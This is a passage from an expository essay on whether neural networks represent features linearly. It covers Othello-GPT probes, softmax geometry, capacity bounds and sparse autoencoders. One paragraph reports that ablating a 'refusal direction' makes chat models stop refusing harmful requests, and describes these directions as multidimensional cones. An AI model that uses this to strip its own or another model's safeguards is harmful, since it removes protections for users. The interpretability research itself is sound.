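Lee and colleagues turn their advice to limit each claim to one feature into a formal definition. It fixes a model $M$, a location $l$ inside it, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and a feature $f$. Specifying the feature means giving a set of possible values, a function $y_f(x)$ that assigns one of them to each input, a loss $\ell_f$ that scores mistakes, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. With $h_M^{(l)}(x)$ for the activation, the model represents the feature linearly if

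$$\exists\, W, b:\quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\ell_f\!\left(W h_M^{(l)}(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\right)\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the left-hand side is the probe's error rate, so $\varepsilon = 0.05$ requires 95 per cent accuracy. The average is over the whole distribution, not just the training sample. This matters because with 500 linearly independent activations in 512 dimensions, a linear map can be found to fit any labels.

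That is the claim about *formation*. The claim about *use* adds that an intervention $\mathcal{I}_f$, which replaces $h_M^{(l)}(x)$ with $\mathcal{I}_f(h_M^{(l)}(x))$, should change the output correspondingly.

Even a tiny model can contain information that a linear probe can read but the model doesn't use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) examined transformers of different depths that had learned to continue games of Othello, a board game. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, chose legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. A linear probe could read the board from its activations about as well as from the first layer of deeper models. The network didn't use this information to choose its moves, though a model with four layers and one head did.

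The definition makes disagreements much easier to settle, because two teams with different results can check whether they used different models, layers, features or data, or whether one tested formation and the other tested use. The definition also has gaps, some of which matter a good deal for the strong version.

The clause about use applies only to features that have already passed the test for formation. A counterexample requires a feature that the network uses but that no linear readout recovers. Such a feature can fail the clause about formation but can never satisfy the clause about use, so showing that the network uses it requires an intervention that doesn't assume a linear format.

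The definition also doesn't test whether a feature is one-dimensional. Suppose a network places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. A readout with seven outputs, each the dot product of the activation with one day's vector, always gives its highest score to the right day. The circle therefore meets the definition, although Lee and colleagues list circular days of the week among the counterexamples to the hypothesis.

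The largest gap in the evidence concerns the claim that all computation decomposes this way. Tests of single features don't show that the list of features is complete, that activations are sparse sums of those features, or that the remainder plays no part. To support the whole claim, researchers would have to rebuild the activations from the listed features alone and show that the network still behaves the same, both on new inputs and after interventions. Even then, the result would cover only the inputs tested.

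### Moves that shield the claim

Defenders of the strong hypothesis can explain away contrary evidence in several ways. If a feature doesn't fit on a line, they can give it a plane, or as many dimensions as it needs. If what the features leave unexplained affects the output, they can call it interference. If a probe fails, they can say it was trained on the wrong variable and propose another. They can also treat the hypothesis as a working assumption, which doesn't have to be true to be useful. Lee and colleagues list more than thirty papers that do this, and two that test the hypothesis statistically.

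The best-known case of changing the variable is Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was lists of moves. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. The rate was 0.02 per cent when they left every game that began with one of the four possible openings out of the training data, so the network hadn't just memorised the games.

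Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each tile as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time at every layer, not much better than the error of about 27 per cent on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7 per cent.

"Emergent World Representations" also tested whether the network uses the board state that the nonlinear probe reads. The researchers adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. The network's predicted moves then fitted the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. The network therefore seemed to use a variable that no linear probe could read, as a counterexample to the strong version must show.

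In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda considered two explanations. The network might use a nonlinear format, or it might store simpler features linearly, from which the nonlinear probe computes the colours. He leaned towards the second, but thought the intervention results were moderate evidence for the first. Olah had predicted that the probe was doing the extra computation, while Martin Wattenberg, a member of the original team, thought the format was nonlinear.

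The clue was a neuron in layer 5 that responded on odd-numbered moves to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2, and on even-numbered moves to the same discs with the colours swapped. That makes sense if the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. The network has to predict moves for both sides, and the rules are the same for each.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". Accuracy rose from 91 per cent at the start of the network to 99.6 per cent at the best layer, while linear probes for black and white never got above 75 per cent. Adding the new probe's vectors to the activations changed the network's moves as effectively as the gradient method had, with 0.10 errors per position. When the change was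 to remove a disc from the board, adding the vectors gave 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method.

The original linear probes failed because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let $m$ be $1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $p$ be $1$ if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is. The disc is black when $mp = 1$. If nobody captures it, $m$ changes sign every turn, so a probe for "black" would need a positive weight on $m$ when black is to move and a negative one when white is. A linear probe has only one weight for $m$, so it can do little better than ignore it. It can still recognise empty tiles, which made up about 53 per cent of the data. If it got all of these right and guessed the colour of the rest, its accuracy would be about 76 per cent, which is close to what both teams found. Nanda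 suspects that the nonlinear probe had learned to compute the XOR of "playing white" and "my colour", which is equivalent to taking this product.

Changing the variable was legitimate here. The new variable explained both why linear probes had failed and why nonlinear ones had succeeded. It also predicted that adding a single vector would change the network's moves in the right way, which could easily have been wrong. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that fit the new variable, some attending only to one's own moves and others only to the opponent's.

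Without evidence of which quantity the network uses, it is too easy to relabel a nonlinear representation of one quantity as a linear representation of another. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravitational forces and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and they suggest that the choice may be subjective. Later layers can help to decide. Newton's law divides by the squared distance, so a network that feeds the neuron's value straight into that calculation is using the square. If other layers first took the square root, for instance to work out a travel time, they would be using the distance, and relabelling the neuron wouldn't make its representation of distance linear.

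The other moves need similar support. Extra dimensions are reasonable if researchers fix their number beforehand and show that the network treats them as a unit. Researchers can calculate the size of interference from the overlaps between atoms and the strengths of the active features, so an error that doesn't match the calculation is not interference. Linearity as a working assumption is a good reason to try a linear method first, but success with methods that presuppose linearity is poor evidence that everything is linear.

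Othello-GPT also shows that finding a linear form for a feature that had seemed nonlinear does little to support the claim that all features are linear. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one where probes could read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it has other, simpler circuits for the endgame, which their account of the board doesn't describe.

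## Why expect linear features, and how far does the evidence for them reach?

A neuron can read a direction with a single dot product, while other formats require more computation. For example, the network that marks French text does so by giving a two-dimensional vector $(x, y)$ a length of 2 instead of 1. No single neuron can read that length, but four neurons can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-y)$, which add up to $|x| + |y|$. The sum lies between 1 and 1.41 for the short vectors and between 2 and 2.83 for the long ones, so a neuron in the next layer can distinguish them with a threshold of 1.7. Reading the length therefore takes four more neurons and one more layer than reading a direction.

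If networks tend to learn features that take little computation to retrieve, that is a good reason to expect directions to be common. It is a weaker reason to expect every feature to be a direction, because a large model has dozens of layers with thousands of neurons in each and can use more computation to retrieve some features. Lee and colleagues describe this idea as one of the earliest explanations of linear features, and as still largely speculative.

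### What next-word prediction favours

A more formal argument starts from the last step of a language model. The model has a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word $y$ in its vocabulary, and it turns the final activation $h$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $P(y) \propto \exp(h \cdot \gamma(y))$. For any two words this gives

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = h \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

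The log-odds between two words are therefore a linear function of the final activation, whatever the model has learned. Gender as a whole has a direction only if the differences between "queen" and "king", "woman" and "man", and every other such pair all point the same way.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) define a linear representation as this shared direction. They prove that if such a direction exists, it gives the weights of a linear probe for the concept. Under further conditions, it also yields a steering vector for the concept. For example, a gender vector raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds between "king" and its French equivalent, "roi". They found shared directions in LLaMA-2 for several concepts, including gender, plurals and translation, but Lee and colleagues report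 that they found none for the relation between a thing and its parts.

Why should the differences line up in the first place? Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, give two reasons, both in a simplified model where each word settles a list of yes-or-no concepts and each context settles only some of them. Suppose that whenever a context leaves gender open, the model assigns the same odds $r$ to the feminine word over the masculine one, for every pair of words. Then

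$$h \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = \ln r = h \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man})\big)$$

for each of those contexts, so the two differences must agree in every direction that the contexts span. The assumption is strict. In real text the odds of a feminine word are hardly the same for monarchs and for nurses.

The other reason comes from training and doesn't need equal odds. When a context does settle the gender, the wrong word should have probability zero, which would take infinite log-odds, so training keeps lengthening the difference between the two word vectors. Gradient descent is known to settle, in this situation, on the direction that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin. That direction depends on the contexts and not on the pair of words, so the differences for all pairs turn towards it. Jiang and colleagues prove this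 for a small part of the real training problem, with one concept and the context vectors held fixed. (A second proof lets both sets of vectors change, but they have to start at right angles and with equal lengths.)

In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between word differences for the same concept was at least 0.97, where 1 means exactly parallel. In LLaMA-2, the change from a French text to its Spanish translation aligned better with differences between French and Spanish words than with most unrelated concepts, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues attribute the lower cosines to the complexity of natural language, and add that abstract concepts may not be one-dimensional.

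*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a related theorem from 2024: under certain conditions, if one model has a linear property, so does every other model that assigns the same probabilities to text, even if it came from a different training run.

But these proofs cover only the last layer. An activation halfway through the network still passes through more attention heads and MLPs before it reaches the word vectors, so the log-odds are generally not a linear function of it.

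### How many features fit

Because so many directions can be nearly at right angles, a shortage of dimensions is no objection in itself, but interference makes the features harder to read back. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. *Linear representation* means that the activation is a sum of feature vectors, $h = \sum_i z_i a_i$. *Linear accessibility* means that each feature also has a fixed probe $b_i$ with

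$$|b_i \cdot h - z_i| < \varepsilon$$

whenever no more than $k$ features are active.

The triangle of three features in a plane shows the difference. When the first two are active at strength 1, dot products understate both. The strengths that reproduce this activation all have the form $(1+t,\, 1+t,\, t)$. If strengths can't be negative, their total is smallest at $t = 0$, so a decoder that minimizes the total recovers $(1, 1, 0)$ exactly. That search is nonlinear, and no set of three linear probes could get every pair right, because a point in a plane has only two independent coordinates.

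For $m$ features of which at most $k$ are active, classical results on compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements) show that a nonlinear decoder needs a dimension $d$ on the order of $k\log(m/k)$. Garg and colleagues prove that for linear probes, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions is sufficient and at least on the order of $\tfrac{k^2}{\log k}\log\tfrac{m}{k}$ is necessary. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the dimension, but the dimension linear probes need grows roughly with $k^2$ rather than $k$. The lower bound holds even if each probe has a bias and a ReLU.

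The square comes from the worst case. If each of the $k$ active features can disturb a reading by $\mu$, and all the disturbances have the same sign, the total is $k\mu$. To keep it below $\varepsilon$, every overlap must stay below $\varepsilon/k$. Random directions achieve this with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$d = \frac{2k^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,(2\ln m - \ln\delta).$$

Disturbances with random signs mostly cancel, however. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks only that the reading work with high probability for a given set of active features, and no longer for every possible set at once. Without other noise, his condition comes to

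$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta},$$

which grows with $k$ and not with its square.

The table applies both formulas to a million features, each either absent (0) or present (1), with $\delta$ set to 1 per cent. An error below 0.5 is enough to tell absent from present, so $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

| Features active at once | Dimensions that suffice for all sets (Garg and colleagues) | Dimensions that suffice for one given set (Vompa) |
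|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 153 |
| 10 | 25,800 | 1,530 |
| 100 | 2,580,000 | 15,300 |

With a hundred active features, the guarantee for all sets is useless, because it requires at least as many dimensions as giving every feature its own, which would take a million. Vompa's guarantee requires far fewer dimensions, but GPT-2 small, with 768, would still meet it for only five active features at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of just under 300 active latents per token in sparse autoencoders trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. For 300 active features, Vompa's formula gives about 46,000 dimensions.

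This doesn't show that language models are too small, because both formulas give the number of dimensions that is enough for random directions, and training can adjust a network's directions. Vompa mentions that features that tend to occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", may overlap in a way that makes them easier to read. A network might also decode in several nonlinear steps, and he cites a proof that transformers can carry out algorithms of this kind.

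The strong version requires activations to be sparse sums of atoms, but it doesn't require that a single dot product can read each atom accurately. A network could write a feature along a fixed direction and still pack its features so densely that every linear probe for it fails. The usual sparse autoencoders could fail for the same reason, because their encoders are linear up to the final threshold. The capacity results therefore make the strong version more plausible, by showing that there may be room for a great many atoms, but they also make a failed probe weaker evidence against it. These results cover storing and reading features, not computing new ones from them.

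### Sentiment, refusal and a bridge

Experiments that change an activation and observe the output give direct evidence for the weak version. One of the most thorough cases is *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, which looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 small with five methods, including a linear probe, the difference between two means and a clustering method that used no labels. It applied them to short invented film reviews that differed in only a few words. The five directions had cosines between 0.73 and 0.99 with one another, and no more than 0.024 with a random direction.

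They then tested the directions on real film reviews in a larger model, Pythia-1.4b. For pairs of reviews that the model classified correctly, they copied the component of the activations along each direction from one review to the other, at a single layer. The best direction, which had been trained to flip answers but only on the invented reviews, flipped the model's answer 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12 to 17 per cent for the other four and 0.6 per cent for a random direction. Similar directions can therefore differ considerably in their effects.

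The same team also tried two- and three-dimensional subspaces, and the flips fell to 49 and then 39 per cent. A plane can do whatever a line within it can, so the extra dimensions should have helped if sentiment needed them. The larger subspaces probably fitted quirks of the invented reviews, so this doesn't prove that sentiment is one-dimensional, but it does favour a single direction as the better summary. In a separate test, ablating the sentiment direction removed 76 per cent of the model's above-chance accuracy on real reviews. Ablating it only at commas, where the model apparently stores a summary of the preceding clause, caused nearly half of that loss.

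Researchers first found that they could make chat models stop refusing harmful requests by ablating one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) confirms that directions control refusal in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, but finds that these directions form cones with up to five dimensions, where a cone contains every sum of a few basis vectors with non-negative weights. Ablating directions sampled from anywhere in such a cone weakened refusal. A search for one effective direction will succeed whether there is only one or a cone of them, so finding one doesn't show how many dimensions the feature has.

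*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) divides refusals into eleven categories, including safety, missing capabilities and unclear requests, and finds a distinct direction for each. Steering along any of these directions produces much the same trade-off, in which refusing more harmful requests also means refusing more harmless ones. Analysis with sparse autoencoders suggests that all the categories share a core of latents, and that each also has its own latents that shape the style of the refusal. The causal finding has therefore held up, but "the refusal direction" is a convenient name for something with several parts.

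Templeton and colleagues found a Golden Gate Bridge feature, without using labels, in a dictionary of 34 million latents for a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. It is active on mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and on pictures of it. When the researchers held the latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is strong evidence that the direction can influence the output, but weaker evidence about its ordinary role, because the latent never reaches such values in normal use.

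Other work suggests that these cases aren't flukes, and it would be surprising if all the results were artefacts. Lee and colleagues list linear representations of place and time, political perspective and truthfulness. They also cite a 2025 study that probed and steered six traits, including sycophancy and pessimism, in models from two families.

Most of this evidence, however, comes from the middle of the network, where the softmax proofs don't apply. On real reviews, swapping sentiment worked best at intermediate layers, and the study of six traits found probing and steering most effective at layer 15 of 28. If the softmax were the main cause of linear structure, the structure should be clearest at the end of the network and fade towards the middle. Lee and colleagues find the opposite, note that the reported nonlinear representations come most often from the last layer, and leave the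 mismatch as an open problem. The argument from dot products applies at every layer, so it is consistent with these results, but it doesn't predict a peak in the middle either.

### From some features to all

The successes are limited evidence for the strong version because they may not be a fair sample of the features that networks use. Researchers found them with probes, difference vectors and sparse autoencoders, all of which look for directions. If only 30 of a network's 100 features had atoms, and linear methods found 27 of them, a list of the successes would contain 27 linear features and no exceptions. If all 100 had atoms, the same methods would give a list of 90, again without exceptions. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know how many searches failed.

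The choice of concepts adds to the problem. The definition Park and colleagues use needs pairs of words that differ in one respect, which suits gender and plurals but not the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no opposite. A sequel, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the definition to concepts without opposites and estimates vectors for more than 900 of them. It takes these concepts from the dictionary database WordNet, which is a real improvement over picking examples by hand.

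However, a larger sample strengthens the evidence only if the test can fail. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the right angles both papers report between concept vectors appear practically everywhere, even where the theory gives no reason to expect them. Random directions would show them too. This objection doesn't apply to the steering results, but it makes the right angles among 900 concepts weak evidence that the model represents those concepts linearly.

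Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, come closer to a fair sample. (This is Noah Smith, not the Lewis Smith of the strong feature hypothesis.) They took 24 factual relations from an existing dataset, such as the one between a country and its capital, and reported the failures along with the successes. For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate a single linear map,

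$$o \approx Ws + b,$$

from the activation $s$ for the subject in a middle layer to the final activation $o$ from which the model produces the answer. They then used the map to edit subjects, for instance so that the model would say Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of edits that worked is the relation's *causality* score.

The score correlated strongly (0.82) with how often subject and object appeared together in the training data. It averaged above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, where the researchers could inspect earlier stages of training, how early or late a relation reached the threshold made little difference. Three models are too few to show how the threshold depends on size, and nobody varied the frequencies experimentally,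 so something correlated with frequency might be the real cause.

For most relations, the score also tracked the model's accuracy. The two clear exceptions were the company that makes a product and the constellation that contains a star. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84 per cent of the time, but only 44 per cent of the edits worked. A star and its constellation had appeared together about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues say it remains an open question how the model recalls these facts.

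The stars aren't yet a counterexample to the strong version. A single map $W$ for the whole relation would describe the computation between two layers, which the strong version allows to be nonlinear. Each constellation could have its own atom, which later layers combine with the question in some complicated way. A linear map may also exist but be harder to estimate for rare facts. Merullo and colleagues say it is unclear whether common concepts are more often linear or only easier to find with current methods.

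Either way, the result weakens the inference from "some features are linear" to "all features are linear". Sentiment, gender and French are among the most common concepts in a model's training data, so the best-known successes involve the concepts on which linear methods work best. These methods would work less well on the rare features that Olah called dark matter.

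## Do sparse dictionaries recover the features that the strong version predicts?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so what it finds doesn't depend on which concepts a researcher thought to test. It is the closest available method to a search for all of a network's features at once. If the strong version is true, larger dictionaries should leave less and less of what the network uses unexplained, separate training runs should find the same features, and those features should reflect what the network has learned. Existing SAEs do poorly on all three, but it is harder to tell whether this is because the hypothesis is false or because the SAEs are inadequate.

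### What a larger dictionary leaves over

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling the dictionary size each time, from 768 latents to 98,304. The mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44. The first doubling reduced the error by 18 per cent and the last by only 6 per cent.

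Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had already seen the improvement level off in 2024. According to Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, the OpenAI team's errors were best described by a power law plus a constant,

$$E(n) = E_\infty + c\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where $n$ is the number of latents. (This is Logan Smith, neither Lewis nor Noah.) Under this formula the error never falls below $E_\infty$, however wide the dictionary. Gao and colleagues speculated that activations contain something denser than sparse features, such as Gaussian noise. The strong version allows for that, provided the network makes no use of it.

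Olah offers a different explanation, that SAEs miss a "dark matter" of rare features. This fits Templeton and colleagues' earlier finding that how often a concept occurs predicts whether an SAE has a latent for it. In Anthropic's note, Olah added that these features matter less because they are uncommon, and he left open whether a far more efficient method could recover them.

If missing atoms were the whole explanation, the error would have a recognisable form. Let $M$ be the set of missing atoms. If they overlap little with everything else, each strength $x_i$ is roughly $a_i \cdot h$, and the error is

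$$e = \sum_{i \in M} x_i a_i \approx \Big(\sum_{i \in M} a_i a_i^\top\Big) h,$$

which is a fixed matrix times the activation. A linear regression from activations to errors should then predict the errors well.

Engels and colleagues ran this regression for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted it on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. It explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. They call the predictable part "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error". In the middle layers, widening the dictionary at a fixed sparsity shrank the linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed about the same across SAEs whose widths differed by orders of magnitude.

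To find out whether the nonlinear part might also be made of atoms, they looked at its length. Suppose an activation is a sum of atoms of length 1 at right angles to one another, each either on ($x_i = 1$) or off ($x_i = 0$). Then

$$\|h\|^2 = \sum_i x_i^2 = \sum_i x_i = \Big(\sum_i a_i\Big)\cdot h,$$

so a linear probe can predict the squared length. For whole activations, probes did this almost perfectly, which Engels and colleagues consider reassuring for the linear representation hypothesis. They did notably worse on the nonlinear error than on the linear error. The test isn't decisive, because atoms whose strengths vary a lot could fail it too ($x_i^2$ is then no longer proportional to $x_i$).

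They also trained a new SAE on each kind of error. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are small, but they are in the same direction as the probe results.

Both kinds of error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues replaced Gemma's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted text less well. Adding back either part of the error improved its predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. An earlier study by Wes Gurnee had suggested that an SAE's errors do more harm than random vectors of the same length. Later work found no extra harm when the errors were compared with vectors pointing from one real activation to another. The likely reason is that a model responds more to changes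 along directions in which its activations normally vary.

The encoder may cause some of the error, because it has only one layer to select which latents should be active. Engels and colleagues replaced it with a slower search for the best combination of the same atoms. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear error hardly changed.

The limit on active latents is a more likely cause of the nonlinear error, because that error shrank when an SAE could use more latents. Most of the SAEs in these comparisons used about 60 per token. If an activation contains 100 atoms, the SAE has to leave out about 40, and which ones it leaves out depends nonlinearly on the activation. So the remainder has not become the harmless noise that the strong version predicts, but nobody has shown that it contains a variable that more atoms couldn't capture.

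### Combinations, exceptions and duplicates

Leask and colleagues call a dictionary *canonical* if it is unique, complete and made of units that can't be divided further. To test for completeness, they copied latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching. A latent that lowers the smaller SAE's error adds something it lacked, while one that raises the error duplicates something it already represented, so the reconstruction contains that information twice.

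Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768 (using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7). One of these 657 was active on the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than usual, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher. One would expect this if 768 latents were too few, and it doesn't count against the strong version.

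Other latents in the larger SAEs were each close to several latents in a smaller one, which is harder to explain by the smaller SAE having too few latents. Leask and colleagues explain it with Smith's example of coloured shapes, in which nine latents for the combinations score better on sparsity than six for the single colours and shapes. A latent for a blue square, pointing halfway between "blue" and "square", would have a cosine of about 0.71 with each, just above the 0.7 threshold.

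As the number of properties grows, a dictionary of combinations becomes much larger than a dictionary of atoms. Four properties with ten values each give 40 atoms but 10,000 combinations. A dictionary could therefore keep gaining interpretable latents for a long time without containing any atom that a much smaller dictionary lacked.

If wide dictionaries do learn combinations, we should be able to decompose their latents. Each of the nine directions in the example is the sum of two vectors from the same set of six, so a second sparse dictionary trained on the nine could recover the six. Leask and colleagues trained such a dictionary, a "meta-SAE" with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs. It described each direction with about four latents on average. It decomposed the latent for Albert Einstein into latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany,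 electricity and words beginning with a capital E.

To check whether such decompositions made sense, they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the parts and asked it to pick the original latent from five candidates. It was right 73 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents.

This is good evidence that many latents in wide SAEs are partly combinations, but it doesn't show that they are only combinations. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions it was trained on. Also, a network might have an atom for Einstein that lies close to those for scientists and Germany because the same later steps have to read all three.

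The preference for fewer active latents can also make a latent with an otherwise clear meaning fail to activate on some inputs that fit it. David Chanin and colleagues named this *feature absorption*. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives an example in which one latent stands for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but an SAE can use one fewer latent by adding the direction for "starts with L" to the "lion" latent and leaving the general latent off. The general latent then means "starts with L, unless the word is lion", and it may have a similar exception for every other L word with its own latent.

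More training data doesn't seem to reduce absorption. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens and found no systematic improvement. The SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than those trained on the most. This makes sense if the reward for sparsity causes absorption, since that reward stays the same however much data there is.

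A network's own way of combining features could give a dictionary several atoms for one concept. Adding vectors doesn't record which of them belong together. A picture of a red circle and a blue square would have the activation

$$d_{\mathrm{red}} + d_{\mathrm{circle}} + d_{\mathrm{blue}} + d_{\mathrm{square}},$$

and so would a picture of a blue circle and a red square. Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas surveyed possible solutions to this *binding* problem in 2024. A network could, for instance, apply one matrix $A$ to everything about the object on the left and another matrix $B$ to everything about the object on the right:

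$$h = A(d_{\mathrm{red}} + d_{\mathrm{circle}}) + B(d_{\mathrm{blue}} + d_{\mathrm{square}}).$$

Exchanging the colours now changes the activation. But red has two directions, $Ad_{\mathrm{red}}$ and $Bd_{\mathrm{red}}$, which may be geometrically unrelated. An SAE would represent them as separate atoms, and with ten positions it would have ten atoms for red.

Every activation in this scheme is still a sparse sum of fixed directions, so the scheme is consistent with the strong version. But the dictionary would not show that the ten latents represent one colour in ten places, or include the matrices that connect them. A researcher who counted latents would overestimate how many concepts the network has, and one who ablated a single "red" latent might wrongly conclude that the network no longer represented red.

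### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose tested whether SAEs with different random starting weights (seeds) learn the same dictionary. They trained two top-k SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the sixth MLP of the small language model Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

They paired the latents twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 per cent of latents were shared. When they trained nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical one still had no partner in any of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared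 30 per cent of their latents.

Many of the latents without partners had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.87 out of 1. But its assigned partner in the other SAE had a different meaning and a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it. Reading the latents of a single SAE therefore doesn't show which ones another run would have found.

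Smith had suggested that SAEs might agree once they were wide enough for all the atoms, but in these experiments wider SAEs agreed less. SAEs agreed more after longer training, and older designs with an $\|f\|_1$ penalty agreed more than top-k SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used such designs and smaller dictionaries, had found that SAEs shared more than 90 per cent of their latents. Changing an SAE's width, training length or design doesn't change the language model, so the amount of disagreement can't be a simple measure of whether the model has atoms. Agreement doesn't prove that the SAEs are correct either, since two SAEs could learn the same nine coloured shapes.

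The overall percentages may average over two quite different groups of latents. In a larger experiment, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 per cent of them, but few latents were close to that average. Many had a match in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group had matches in almost none.

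The unstable latents, which reappeared in at most 5 per cent of runs, contributed much less to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because the unstable latents were active less than half as often. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to both. Automatic descriptions of the unstable latents mentioned substrings 39 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the stable latents, whose descriptions more often involved phrases or grammatical roles.

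GPT-2 may well have a core of atoms that SAEs recover reliably, but the strong version requires more than a core, and the unstable latents aren't just noise. Individually they didn't reappear across runs, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, as different sets of axes can describe the same space. This part was large, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of GPT-2's 768, and subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal by chance. But a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one SAE from their directions worked almost as well on another SAE, so chance is probably not the whole explanation.

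Two explanations fit this result. The shared region may contain real atoms that SAEs can't identify. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this can happen by training SAEs on artificial data built from known features confined to a low-dimensional subspace. The SAEs found the subspace but not the features. Alternatively, the region may contain multidimensional features with no preferred axes, and so no individual atoms to find. Comparing seeds alone can't show which explanation is right.

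Too little training data also explains some of the disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, 2 per cent of latents had a strict match in the 500-million-token SAE after training on 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent did after 50 million. The SAEs needed far less data to come close to the full SAE's reconstruction than to learn similar latents.

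They also prove that, as the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a random fraction of it will end up with the same latents as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training finds the best dictionary and that this dictionary is unique, apart from the order of its latents. But uniqueness is in dispute, so the theorem doesn't show whether the 29 per cent would rise to 100 with enough data.

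### Random weights and ordinary probes

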